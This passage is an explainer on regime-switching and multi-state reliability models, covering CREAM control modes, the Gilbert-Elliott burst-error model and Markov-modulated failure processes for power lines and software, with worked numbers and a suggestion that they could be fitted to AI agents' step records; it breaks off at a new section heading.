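# Regime-switching and multi-state reliability models, and how they could be fitted to AI agents' runs

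## Failure rates that depend on the mode a component is in

Reliability engineering studies how often things fail and how long they work before failing. It usually estimates one number per component, for instance that a valve sticks once in ten thousand openings, or that an operator misreads a gauge three times in a thousand. Regime-switching and multi-state models instead treat a component as being, at any moment, in one of a few conditions with different error rates, and they describe how it moves among them. AI agents (language models that work through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results) are an obvious candidate for these models because an agent can leave a record of every step, and its errors may come in spells.

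A mode is a named way of working that an analyst assigns, such as "following a procedure". A regime is a state in a statistical model that has its own error rate and tends to persist, and it does not have to match any mode that a person would recognise.

### Two components with the same average

Suppose two components, A and B, both make errors on 1% of their steps in the long run. A has a 0.01 chance of error at every step, whatever happened before. B's chance of error per step is 0.001 on ten jobs out of eleven and 0.1 on the other, which also averages 0.01. Each job is 20 steps, and for now B stays in one mode throughout each job.

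If a single error ruins a job, B is the better component. It gets through 90.2% of its jobs without an error, against 81.8% for A, because B's errors pile up in a few jobs that were mostly lost anyway. Now suppose that a checker can repair two errors per job, so that only the third one does harm. A then fails about once in 1,000 jobs and B about once in 34. The ranking has flipped, and the 1% average is the same throughout. (Communications engineers call errors that cluster like B's burst errors.)

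### The terms, with their formulas

The failure rate, or hazard, is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Write $T$ for the step at which the first failure comes. Then

$h(n) = P(T = n \mid T \ge n)$.

In continuous time, the failure rate is the chance of failing within a very short interval, given survival to its start, divided by the interval's length: $h(t) = f(t)/R(t)$, where $f$ is the probability density of the failure time and $R(t)$ is the chance of surviving to time $t$.

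Reliability is that chance of survival. Over $n$ steps it is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

$R(n) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(n))$.

A's failure rate is constant, so $R(20) = 0.99^{20} = 0.818$. B's failure rate, averaged over the jobs still running, starts at 0.01 and drops to about 0.0023 by step 20, although B never improves within any job. The average drops because most of the bad jobs have failed by then, so nearly all the jobs still running are good ones.

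B's condition need not last exactly one job. To let a spell start and stop at any step, B needs a rule of movement, and the simplest is a Markov chain: a process in which the next state depends on the present state and on nothing earlier. If $S_t$ is the regime at step $t$,

$P(S_{t+1}=j \mid S_t=i, S_{t-1}, \ldots) = p_{ij}$.

The transition matrix $P$ is the table of these $p_{ij}$, with one row for each present regime and one column for each next regime, and every row adds up to 1. Suppose B leaves its good regime with probability 0.002 per step and its bad regime with probability 0.02:

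| From / to | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The dwell time $D$ is how long the process stays in a regime before leaving. In a Markov chain, the diagonal of the transition matrix gives its distribution: $P(D=d) = p_{ii}^{\,d-1}(1-p_{ii})$, with a mean of $1/(1-p_{ii})$. B's good spells therefore last 500 steps on average and its bad spells 50.

The stationary distribution $\pi$ is the long-run share of time in each regime. These shares add up to 1 and stay the same after another step of the chain, so $\pi = \pi P$. With two regimes, the bad regime's share is the chance of entering it divided by the sum of the chances of entering and leaving it, here $0.002/(0.002+0.02) = 1/11$. Weighting each regime's error rate $e_i$ by its share and summing gives the average error rate, $\sum_i \pi_i e_i = 0.01$.

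If both rows of the matrix are instead (10/11, 1/11), B draws its regime afresh at every step. The stationary distribution and the 1% average stay the same. But a bad spell now lasts 1.1 steps on average, and B's errors are independent of each other, like A's, so the extra risk in B came from the dwell times.

### CREAM's four control modes

People who assess the safety of nuclear plants need error probabilities for operators as well as for pumps, and the methods for estimating them go under the name of human reliability analysis. Hollnagel (1998), in *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, tied the probability of a failed action to how much control the operator has over the situation. He distinguished four control modes. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, an unpublished working paper, set them out with these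 intervals:

| Control mode | What governs the next action | Probability that an action fails | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Wider objectives, with time to consider them | 0.000005 to 0.01 | 2,000 |
| Tactical | A planned procedure, with some ad hoc deviations | 0.001 to 0.1 | 100 |
| Opportunistic | Surface features of the situation, or habit | 0.01 to 0.5 | 50 |
| Scrambled | Nothing predictable | 0.1 to 1 | 10 |

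In the basic version of the method, an analyst rates nine "common performance conditions", including available time, training, procedures and the quality of the crew's collaboration. After adjusting for conditions that affect each other, the analyst counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it, and the two counts determine the mode. Bedford and Bayley applied this rule to all 31,104 possible combinations of ratings. It gave tactical control for 52% of them, opportunistic for 37%, scrambled for about 7% and strategic for 4%. These percentages are not a stationary distribution, because they count possible combinations without accounting for how often each occurs at work.

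The intervals overlap heavily. An observed failure rate of 0.005 fits both strategic and tactical control, and every rate from 0.001 to 0.5 fits at least two modes. Only rates outside that range fit a single mode. An operator who switches between modes can also average about 0.005, for example by spending 95% of actions at a rate of 0.0001 and 5% at a rate of 0.1. An analyst therefore cannot tell from an average rate which mode someone was in, or whether there was only one.

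Bedford and Bayley's results count against narrowing the intervals. In the extended version of CREAM, the analyst picks one of 13 types of failure, takes its nominal probability (from 0.0005 to 0.2) and scales it up or down by the performance conditions. All 13 of the resulting probabilities fell inside the interval of the corresponding control mode for fewer than 1% of the combinations of conditions. For one failure type and one combination picked at random, the basic and extended versions agreed about 70% of the time. Redrawing the boundaries between modes cannot fully fix this, because the scrambled and opportunistic intervals span factors of only 10 and 50. The nominal probabilities for observation errors alone differ by a factor of 70, and the performance conditions multiply them all by the same weight.

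Bedford and Bayley note that Hollnagel offered these probabilities as plausible rather than definitive. On the web page *CREAM*, to which he added a disclaimer in 2012, Hollnagel calls the whole method obsolete, partly because it focuses on how actions fail rather than how performance varies, and partly because it isolates the human from the rest of the system. CREAM is still a good illustration of failure rates that depend on a mode, but its intervals shouldn't be applied to AI agents.

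Analysts also disagree when assigning modes. In *A French Experiment about CREAM*, Fauchille and Roisin (2016) found that their colleagues at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN rated the conditions of the same event differently. For example, alarms often ring in a control room, and CREAM doesn't specify when the noise becomes "incompatible" with the work. The institute wrote its own guide to settle such cases. Deeter (2012), in *Human reliability analysis in healthcare*, applied CREAM to hospital events and found no significant agreement among independent analysts. Both studies had few cases, but both suggest that mode assignments are unreliable, and an error rate "in tactical control" means little if two analysts disagree about when control was tactical. In *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM*, Kim, Seong and Hollnagel (2006) replaced the fixed rule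 with a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, which gives a best estimate of the mode from whatever information about the context is available. This better reflects the uncertainty about which mode someone is in, but leaves open how long that mode will last.

### Movement between the modes

CREAM's table contains no probabilities of moving from one mode to another. The basic method assigns each task a mode based on the ratings of its conditions, so two tasks with the same ratings get the same mode regardless of what happened before them. An analyst can add this dependence by hand. Fauchille and Roisin describe worsening the ratings for a second action when the first has failed, which raises the second action's failure probability, but the analyst chooses how much to change the ratings.

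The theory behind the modes, Hollnagel's contextual control model (COCOM, 1993), does cover how people move between them. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, quote him as attributing a change of mode to "a combination of situational and person (or internal) conditions". Two conditions stand out in *Human Cognition Modeling in Air Traffic Management Safety Assessment* (Blom, Daams and Nijhuis, 2001): how much time the person feels there is, and whether the previous action worked. An operator in scrambled control who makes a wrong move has even less time and panics more, while a right move brings the goal closer and restores some control. Hollnagel also expected people to move through the modes in order, from strategic through tactical and opportunistic to scrambled, and back the same way. On these accounts, COCOM gives causes and an order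 for changes of mode but no probabilities.

Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, counted actual movements. They had 24 teams of four people run a simulated gas network for about an hour each, and a researcher assigned a mode to every minute of the recordings. Sorted by direction, the changes of mode were these:

| Mode the team left | All exits | One mode towards more control | One mode towards less control | Skipped a mode |
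|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 45 | 45 | – | 0 |
| Opportunistic | 121 | 77 | 44 | 0 |
| Tactical | 95 | 5 | 87 | 3 (to scrambled) |
| Strategic | 19 | – | 17 | 2 (to opportunistic) |

Of 280 mode changes, 275 were to a neighbouring mode. The other five skipped a mode, and Stanton and colleagues count all five against the theory, even though they allow for direct moves between tactical and scrambled control in their introduction. The order of the modes holds up well either way, but the measurement has some limitations. A second researcher coded only three of the 24 recordings, and Stanton and colleagues report agreement as a rank correlation (0.79), a measure that can be high even when two coders often choose different labels. Coding by the minute misses any faster switches. The counts also combine teams that worked in one room with teams that worked apart, although the two groups spent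 different amounts of time in some modes.

The bigger gap for a reliability model is that the table shows only where teams went when they left a mode, while a transition matrix also needs the chance of staying. From opportunistic control, 44 of 121 exits led to scrambled control. If teams stayed opportunistic for four minutes on average, the chance of moving to scrambled control in the next minute would be 0.25 × 44/121, or about 0.09. With an average stay of ten minutes, which the counts also allow, it would be under 0.04.

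Blom and colleagues built a complete switching rule for a simulated air traffic controller with two modes, tactical and opportunistic. The controller drops into opportunistic mode when too many tasks are waiting, or when it has issued too many corrective instructions in the last two minutes. In that mode it works through its general tasks faster and makes more mistakes. Human-factors experts supplied the details, which were not fitted to recorded switches. The simulated times for detecting a stray aircraft agreed well with measured ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the switching rule directly, because the controller's mode can't be inferred from a detection time.

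Their rule also differs from B's Markov chain, in which errors have no effect on later regimes or errors. In COCOM and the simulated controller, a bad outcome helps to cause the bad mode, which makes further errors more likely. Both mechanisms produce clusters of errors, but only the second gives a reason to think that catching an early mistake would prevent a spell in the bad mode. A Markov chain can accommodate the feedback if its states include the recent outcomes, but it then needs many more states.

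### What a formal version must specify

To turn the idea of modes into a model that someone could fit and test, an analyst has to specify four things.

1. The list of regimes. CREAM has four modes and Blom and colleagues made do with two. The number is an assumption until data support it.
2. The error rate in each regime. This has to be a value, or a probability distribution over values. An interval that spans a factor of 100, as the tactical one does, is too loose to predict from, and it overlaps with its neighbours.
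3. The movement between regimes. A transition matrix is enough if the regime changes independently of the errors. Otherwise the model needs a rule that takes past outcomes as an input.
4. What the analyst observes. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, assigned a mode to each interval of an emergency exercise, and had to add questionnaires to their recordings because nobody can see how much time a team feels it has. Where the record holds only actions and their results, the regime itself is hidden and the analyst must infer it, which is the job of a hidden Markov model. The record also has to show whether an error ended the run. After a fatal error there are no further steps to observe, so a log that stops at the first failure contains no direct evidence of whether a second would have followed.

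## A two-regime error model worked through with numbers

The simplest model that specifies all four of these things has two regimes and comes from telephone engineering. A binary channel carries zeros and ones, and noise flips some of them. The standard model gave every digit the same chance of flipping, whatever had happened to its neighbours. Gilbert (1960), in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*, pointed out that radio static and switching noise produce errors in bursts, which a model that treats each digit independently can't reproduce.

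Gilbert calculated the capacity of such a line, the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. In his model, a two-state Markov chain switches between a good regime with no errors and a bad one in which each digit has a fixed chance of error. The capacity was higher than that of a line with the same average error rate but independent errors, though often only slightly.

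Gilbert also compared the model with two real telephone circuits. A constant error rate of about 0.5% fitted one well. The other, a long-distance line, needed both regimes. It entered the bad one with probability 0.003 per digit, left it with probability 0.034, and got 16% of digits wrong while there. Its bad spells therefore lasted about 29 digits on average. Gilbert chose these two circuits from thousands because they were among the noisiest, so the comparison shows that the model can fit a real line but not how many lines it fits.

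Three years later, Elliott was trying to predict how often error-correcting codes fail. Such a code adds check digits to each block so that the receiver can repair a limited number of errors, and a block with more errors than that is lost. The average error rate doesn't determine how often blocks are lost, so *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels* (1963) uses $P(m,n)$, the probability of exactly $m$ errors in a block of $n$ digits. The model now called the Gilbert-Elliott model also gives the good regime its own error rate.

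*Delay-Sensitive Communication over Fading Channel* (2013) notes that the name "Gilbert–Elliott" often refers to a much wider class of channels with several states. Other papers simplify the model. In *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019), a wireless link delivers every packet in the good regime and none in the bad one, so an observer can tell the regime from the record of errors. If the error rate in each regime is strictly between 0 and 1, no single outcome reveals the regime. This is the version to start from for an agent that still gets most steps right in its bad regime.

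### The example

Suppose a process makes an error with probability 0.002 per step in its good regime and 0.05 in its bad one. After each step it moves from good to bad with probability 0.01 and from bad to good with probability 0.09. Good spells then last 100 steps on average and bad spells about 11.

The bad regime's long-run share of steps is $0.01/(0.01+0.09) = 0.1$. The mean error rate is $0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0068$, of which the bad regime contributes $0.005$, or almost three quarters.

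*Guessing Random Additive Noise Decoding of Network Coded Data* (2022) defines the memory of a two-regime channel as 1 minus the two switching probabilities, here $1 - 0.01 - 0.09 = 0.9$. If the process is in the bad regime now, the chance that it is there again $k$ steps later is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^k$. That is 0.91 after one step, 0.41 after ten and 0.105 after fifty, by which time the starting regime hardly matters. (In matrix terms, the memory is the second eigenvalue of $P$, which *On the Queueing Behavior of Random Codes over a Gilbert-Elliot Erasure Channel* (2010) gives as what sets the speed of this convergence.)

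If the memory is zero, the two rows of $P$ are identical and errors are independent, as with component B. *Effect of payload size on goodput when message segmentations occur* (2019) lists two other cases of independent errors, in which one of the switching probabilities is zero and the process eventually stays in one regime.

### Deriving the survival formula

Now suppose that the first error ends the run, and we want the reliability $R(n)$ over $n$ steps. Surviving a step is evidence about the regime, so the calculation has to track the probability of each regime from step to step. Multiplying 0.9932 by itself $n$ times would be wrong because it ignores this evidence.

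It needs three ingredients. The row vector $\delta$ holds the probabilities of starting in each regime. The matrix $D$ has the chances of getting a step right on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $P$ is the transition matrix:

$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.998 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.09 & 0.91 \end{pmatrix}.$

Take the stationary start, $\delta = (0.9,\ 0.1)$.

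1. Survive the first step. Multiplying $\delta$ by $D$ gives $(0.8982,\ 0.0950)$. The first number is the chance that the process was in the good regime and made no error, and the second is the same for the bad regime. They add up to 0.9932.
2. Move. Multiplying by $P$ redistributes this probability between the regimes and gives $(0.897768,\ 0.095432)$. The sum is still 0.9932, because every row of $P$ adds up to 1.
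3. Repeat. Each further step multiplies the vector by $D$ and then by $P$, so after $n$ steps it is $\delta(DP)^n$.
4. Add up. The run may have survived in either regime, so the last operation sums the two entries. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, does this.

The result is

$R(n) = \delta\,(DP)^n\,\mathbf{1}.$

For two steps it gives 0.98663, against $0.9932^2 = 0.98645$ for independent errors. The difference is tiny, but it compounds.

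The same method works for records in which errors don't end the run. If $E$ is the diagonal matrix of error rates, each error contributes a factor of $EP$, just as each success contributes a factor of $DP$. For example, the chance of a success followed by two errors is $\delta\,(DP)(EP)(EP)\,\mathbf{1}$. *ARQ with Cumulative Feedback to Compensate for Burst Errors* (2018) builds one such matrix for each possible observation and describes the Gilbert–Elliott model as a special case of the hidden Markov model.

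### Survival over 100 steps

The product $DP$ is

$DP = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98802 & 0.00998 \\ 0.0855 & 0.8645 \end{pmatrix}.$

A computer can multiply it out a hundred times. The eigenvalues of $DP$ give a shortcut, because any survival curve in this model is a weighted sum of their $n$th powers. They are 0.99458 and 0.85794, and only the weights depend on the start:

| Start | $R(n)$ | 10 steps | 100 steps |
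|---|---|---|---|
| Good regime | $1.0250 \times 0.99458^n - 0.0250 \times 0.85794^n$ | 0.965 | 0.595 |
| Stationary | $0.9899 \times 0.99458^n + 0.0101 \times 0.85794^n$ | 0.940 | 0.575 |
| Bad regime | $0.6737 \times 0.99458^n + 0.3263 \times 0.85794^n$ | 0.709 | 0.391 |
| Errors wrongly taken as independent | $0.9932^n$ | 0.934 | 0.505 |

When runs start from the stationary distribution, assuming independent errors overstates the failure rate. Under independence, 49% of runs fail within 100 steps, compared with 43% under the regime model. The relative gap in survival widens with run length, and at 500 steps about 6.5% of runs survive under the regime model, twice the 3.3% under independence. Both calculations use the same average error rate, but under the regime model much of the risk falls on runs that spend a long time in the bad regime, and further errors in a run that has already failed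 don't add to the number of failed runs.

For a run that starts in the bad regime, the independent figure of 0.505 is too high, since the correct figure is 0.391. If every run starts in the good regime, say because the process has just been reset, the correct figure is 0.595. Whether the independent figure is too high or too low therefore depends on where runs start, and assuming a stationary start needs separate evidence.

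Short tests can also understate the risk of longer runs when every run starts in the good regime. Ten-step runs that start there succeed 96.5% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 0.0035 per step. Assuming independent errors at that rate, the predicted survival over 100 steps is 0.70, but the true figure is 0.595. The prediction is too high because the short tests mostly end before the first bad spell begins.

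### The failure rate among surviving runs

The failure rate follows from the survival curve as $h(n) = 1 - R(n)/R(n-1)$. It changes even though the error rate within each regime is fixed:

| Start | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regime | 0.0020 | 0.0045 | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| Stationary | 0.0068 | 0.0058 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| Bad regime | 0.0500 | 0.0209 | 0.0093 | 0.0055 |

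The failure rate in all three rows settles at 0.0054, which is 1 minus the larger eigenvalue, because the mix of regimes among the surviving runs also settles. From a stationary start, 10% of runs are in the bad regime at first. Errors remove these runs faster than the others while switching moves new ones in, and the two effects balance when 7.1% of the survivors are in the bad regime. The failure rate is then $0.929 \times 0.002 + 0.071 \times 0.05 = 0.0054$. From a good start, the bad regime's share rises from zero to the same 7.1%, and the failure rate rises with it.

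The process in this model neither wears out nor improves with experience, though the first row alone could suggest wear and the second alone could suggest improvement. A falling failure rate doesn't prove switching either, since component B had one in the earlier example, where its mode never changed during a job. The declining failure rates that researchers have found in AI benchmark data are therefore not enough to show either improvement or switching.

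The long-run figure also stays below the mean error rate of 0.0068. Both figures correctly describe the same process, but the long-run figure is the error rate among runs that have survived a long time, while the mean rate is measured in runs that continue after each error.

### When the run continues after an error

Suppose now that errors are non-fatal, so that the record shows what comes next. An error is evidence of the bad regime. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the process was in the bad regime when it made the error is

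$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.0068} = 0.735.$

After an error, the agent is in the bad regime at the next step with probability $0.735 \times 0.91 + 0.265 \times 0.01 = 0.672$. The chance of another error at that step is $0.672 \times 0.05 + 0.328 \times 0.002 = 0.034$, five times the average of 0.0068. If errors were independent, the chance would stay at 0.0068.

The raised risk fades at the speed set by the memory. LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels*, a page from an online tutorial on communications, gives a formula for the chance that two steps $k$ apart both hold errors. Dividing it by the mean error rate gives, for this example,

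$P(\text{error } k \text{ steps after an error}) = 0.0068 + 0.0305 \times 0.9^k.$

This comes to 0.025 after five steps, 0.017 after ten and 0.011 after twenty.

A success right after the error barely lowers the risk of another, because most steps in the bad regime are successes too. The chance of an error on the step after that success is still 0.031. If each outcome depended only on the one before it, the success would return the chance to 0.0066. A risk that stays high through intervening successes is therefore better evidence for a persistent regime than consecutive errors are.

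In Gilbert's original version, errors happen only in the bad regime, so an error shows which regime the process is in, and earlier history has no further effect on what follows. *The Binary Regenerative Channel* (1968) calls this a renewal process, in which the gaps between errors are independent, and describes a generalisation by Elliott in which each gap depends on the one before. When both regimes produce errors, as here, history before the last gap also has a small effect. The chance of another error is 0.0449 after two consecutive errors and 0.0455 after three.

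Errors on consecutive steps are rare, so they make a poor test for clustering on a short record. In 10,000 steps the process makes about 68 errors. On average, only 2.3 of these immediately follow another error, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent, and a single log could easily contain none. Counting all pairs of errors at most ten steps apart gives about 17, compared with 4.6 under independence, which is much easier to distinguish from chance. Estimating the regimes' parameters from such a record is harder than detecting the clusters and requires the methods for hidden Markov models.

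### Why the same assumption errs in both directions

Assuming that steps are independent underestimates the chance of two errors in a row. Because the regimes persist, the probability that two consecutive steps both fail is 0.000187 higher than it would be under independence, and the probability that both succeed is higher by the same amount. This increase barely changes the probability of two successes, which would be 0.98645 under independence, but it makes two errors about five times as likely, since their probability would be only 0.000046.

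Over longer blocks the whole distribution of errors spreads out. These are Elliott's $P(m,n)$ for 100 steps from a stationary start:

| Errors in 100 steps | Independent errors | Two regimes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| One | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Two | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| Three or more | 3.1% | 6.0% |

The expected number of errors is 0.68 in both columns. If any error is fatal, only the first row matters, and assuming independence overstates the risk. If a supervisor or a checking routine can repair two errors per run, the last row matters, and assuming independence understates the risk by half. So whether independence is a cautious assumption depends on how many errors the system tolerates.

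The wider spread also affects tests that assume independent errors. Chao (1973), in *Statistical Properties of Gilbert's Burst Noise Model*, found that the usual binomial test, which compares the number of errors with what a constant error rate would produce, rejects more channels with small error rates when their errors come in bursts than when they are independent. The table illustrates this. Suppose that an error rate of 0.68% is acceptable and a process fails the test if it makes three or more errors in 100 steps. If errors were independent, the test would reject a process with that rate 3.1% of the time, but with the two regimes of the example it does so 6.0% of the time.

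### A rival mechanism with the same record

The regimes in this model switch independently of errors, whereas in Hollnagel's account of control modes, errors also help to cause the bad mode. In general, a record of errors isn't enough to distinguish the two.

LNTwww describes a model by McCullough, from 1968, in which the regime can change only immediately after an error. The tutorial also gives formulas that turn any Gilbert–Elliott model into a McCullough model whose errors have exactly the same statistical properties. For the running example, the two versions are these:

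| | Gilbert–Elliott | McCullough |
|---|---|---|
| When the regime can change | After any step | Only after an error |
| Error rate, good regime | 0.002 | 0.0054 |
| Error rate, bad regime | 0.05 | 0.142 |
| Chance of leaving the good regime, each time a change is possible | 0.01 | 0.186 |
| Chance of leaving the bad regime, each time a change is possible | 0.09 | 0.697 |
| Long-run share of steps in the bad regime | 10% | 1% |

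If both versions start from their stationary distributions, they give every sequence of successes and errors the same probability, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. They differ in almost everything else, including the error rate in the bad regime and the share of time the process spends there.

McCullough's version is odd as a description of work, since the process can leave its bad regime only by making another error. But in his version and Hollnagel's account, unlike the Gilbert–Elliott version, catching an error in time can prevent a bad spell. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone has to intervene, for example by correcting a random half of the errors as they happen and comparing what follows, or record something about the process besides whether each step succeeded.

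## Failure rates driven by a changing environment

The Gilbert–Elliott model moves in discrete time steps, but power lines and computer servers run in continuous time, and their failure rates often change because of something external, such as a storm or a surge in demand. The standard model for this case is the Markov-modulated Poisson process. In an ordinary Poisson process, events arrive independently of each other at a constant rate. In the modulated version, a background Markov chain represents the environment, and the rate jumps whenever the chain changes state.

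### Generator, rates and survival

*Failure Bunching Phenomena in Electric Power Transmission Systems* (Billinton, Singh and Acharya, 2005) includes an example of an overhead power line. Normal weather lasts 200 hours on average and adverse weather lasts 2, so the weather is adverse about 1% of the time. The line fails once a year on average. If half of its failures happen in adverse weather, its failure rate is 0.505 per year of normal weather and 50.5 per year of adverse weather.

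In continuous time, a generator matrix $Q$ takes the place of the transition matrix. Its entry $q_{ij}$ is the rate of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$, and the diagonal entries make each row add up to zero. The rate matrix $\Lambda$ has the failure rates on its diagonal. In units of one year (8,760 hours), the line has

$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -43.8 & 43.8 \\ 4380 & -4380 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0 \\ 0 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$

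The probability of no failure by time $t$ follows much as in the discrete model. If the row vector $v(t)$ holds the chances that the line has survived and is in each regime, then $v' = v(Q-\Lambda)$, because switching moves probability between regimes and failures remove it. From a start $\delta$, this gives

$R(t) = \delta\, e^{(Q-\Lambda)t}\,\mathbf{1}.$

*Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes* (Mandjes and Spreij, 2018) derives the same formula with rows and columns exchanged. The formula is the continuous version of $\delta(DP)^n\mathbf{1}$, because over a short step $dt$ the matrix $DP$ is roughly $I + (Q-\Lambda)\,dt$. From a stationary start, the line has a probability of 0.370 of running for a year without failing, compared with 0.368 under a constant rate of one failure a year.

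### The variance of the failure count

If the line returns to service after each failure, its failures can be counted. In a Poisson process the variance of the count equals its mean, and a changing rate adds to the variance. With two regimes and a stationary start, the covariance between the failure rate now and the rate a time $s$ later is $\pi_1\pi_2(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)^2e^{-cs}$, where $c$ is the sum of the two switching rates. Adding this up over all pairs of moments in a window of length $t$, and dividing by the mean count $\bar\lambda t$, gives

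$\dfrac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = 1 + \dfrac{2\pi_1\pi_2(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)^2}{c\,\bar\lambda}\left[1-\dfrac{1-e^{-ct}}{ct}\right].$

For more than two regimes, the ratio over a long window is $1 + 2\pi\Lambda D\Lambda\mathbf{1}/\bar\lambda$ in the notation used here, where $D$ is the deviation matrix in *Diffusion limits for a Markov modulated binomial counting process* (Spreij and Storm, 2019). This matrix adds up, over all future times, how far the chance of being in each regime is from its long-run value.

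For the power line, the ratio over one year is 1.01. Someone with only yearly counts would need tens of thousands of them to distinguish the line's failures from a Poisson process, even though the failure rate rises a hundredfold in bad weather.

### Very fast and very slow switching

The effect is so small because the weather changes many times between failures. Suppose the two failure rates and the 1% share of adverse weather stay the same and only the length of the spells changes:

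| Average spells of normal and adverse weather | No failure in a year | Variance ÷ mean over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishingly short | 0.368 | 1 |
| 200 hours and 2 hours | 0.370 | 1.01 |
| 20,000 hours and 200 hours | 0.477 | 2.08 |
| Endless | 0.598 | 25.5 |

In the top row the process has become an ordinary Poisson process with the average rate. Mandjes and Spreij prove this by multiplying the generator by a factor that goes to infinity. They also point out that rapid switching is unrealistic for some environments, such as the state of an economy.

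In the bottom row, $Q$ is zero, so no line ever switches state. The survival formula reduces to $R(t)=\sum_i \pi_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$, a mixture in which 99% of lines always have the low failure rate and 1% always have the high one. This is frailty, and component B was an example of it as long as its mode never changed during a job.

Comparing windows of different lengths helps to separate frailty from switching. With endless spells, the variance-to-mean ratio grows in proportion to the window, reaching 246 over ten years. With spells of 20,000 and 200 hours, it levels off at about 2.1. A ratio from a single window length can't distinguish the two, since a milder difference between lines would also produce 2.1.

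### Power lines that fail together

Whether switching counts as fast depends on the event of interest. A single line's yearly failure count averages over dozens of storms. A customer served by two parallel lines, however, loses power only if the second line fails before crews have repaired the first, and repairs take only hours, which is too short for the weather to average out much.

Gaver, Montmeat and Patton proposed a model with two kinds of weather for this problem in 1964, and Billinton and Bollinger analysed it as a Markov process in 1968. *Weather Effect Considerations in Reliability Evaluation of Electrical Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Acharya, 2005) reports that the early work relied on approximate equations, which gave inconsistent results. The Markov version tracks the weather and the condition of every line together, so two lines, each either working or failed, need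 eight states under two kinds of weather.

Acharya solved it for the lines described above, with an average repair time of 7.5 hours and no repairs during adverse weather. The table shows how many times more often all the lines are out together than a constant failure rate predicts:

| Share of each line's failures in adverse weather | Two lines | Three lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 46 |
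| 50% | 7.5 | 189 |
| 90% | 21 | 993 |

A rough calculation explains the factor of 7.5. Two lines together have about two failures a year. If the failure rate is constant, the other line has a 0.086% chance of failing during a 7.5-hour repair, which gives 0.0017 double failures a year. If the rate depends on the weather, one of those two failures happens in bad weather, which then lasts another two hours on average. The other line has a 1.1% chance of failing before the bad weather ends, so these cases alone give 0.011 double failures a year. The remaining cases bring the total to 0.0128, about 7.5 times the constant-rate figure.

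The main reason is that the lines share their weather. If each line had its own independent weather, double failures would occur only about 0.002 times a year. The ban on repairs in bad weather matters less, because without it the factor would still be about six. The same applies to an AI agent and a second model that checks its work if the same difficult input raises both of their error rates.

Estimating the factor in practice requires data that utilities mostly lack. Acharya cites figures from Alberta Power for 1986 to 1990, in which adverse weather caused about 33% of interruptions on 144 kV lines and 45% on 240 kV lines. With the assumed weather durations, those shares would correspond to factors of roughly four and six for two lines. But Billinton and colleagues note that utilities usually record the cause of each failure but not how long adverse weather lasted, including periods without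 failures. Without that exposure time, utilities can't calculate the failure rate in adverse weather.

Two regimes may also be too few. Acharya added a third kind of weather, major storms, which come about once a year and last an hour. If half of all failures happen in bad weather and half of those happen in major storms, two lines fail together about 42 times as often as they would at a constant failure rate.

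Billinton and colleagues distinguish this "failure bunching" from common-mode failure, where a single event such as a collapsing tower takes out both lines. In bunching, the lines fail independently given the weather. The two mechanisms can produce almost the same number of double failures. A common-mode rate of 0.01 a year, with constant weather, gives 0.0117 double failures a year, compared with 0.0128 from changing weather alone. Telling the two apart requires the times of the failures or a record of the weather.

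### Software and the operation it runs

For software, the environment can be the operation the program is carrying out. Özekici and Soyer let a Markov process choose the operation and gave each operation its own failure rate. The operational profile therefore affects reliability even if nobody changes the code. Suppose a program fails 0.001 times per hour in routine work and 0.1 times per hour while importing files. Testers who spend 1% of their time on imports see about 0.002 failures per hour, and users who spend 10% of theirs see about 0.011.

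Software also differs from a power line in that programmers remove faults as they find them. The classic model by Jelinski and Moranda starts with $n$ faults, each of which surfaces at rate $\lambda$ and is then removed, so after $k$ failures the program fails at rate $\lambda(n-k)$. Spreij and Storm describe a Markov-modulated version in which $\lambda$ depends on the current regime. The chance that none of the $n$ faults has surfaced by time $t$ is then $\delta\,e^{(Q-n\Lambda)t}\,\mathbf{1}$. This is higher than the $n$th power of the chance that a single fault has not surfaced, because all the faults go through the same sequence of operations.

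Removing one fault out of ten lowers the failure rate by 10%, while switching from imports to routine work in the example lowers it by 99%. A program can therefore seem to improve in testing only because the testers have moved on to easier operations.

When a log records the operation, an analyst can estimate each operation's failure rate by dividing its failures by the time spent on it. Landon, Özekici and Soyer (2013) treated the regime as hidden. *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework* (Avanzi, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Landon, Özekici and Soyer inferred the software's state from its failures and labelled the states "excellent", "good" and "bad". Those labels rank the regimes by quality but don't identify what put the software into any of them.

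### Road accidents in an unobserved environment

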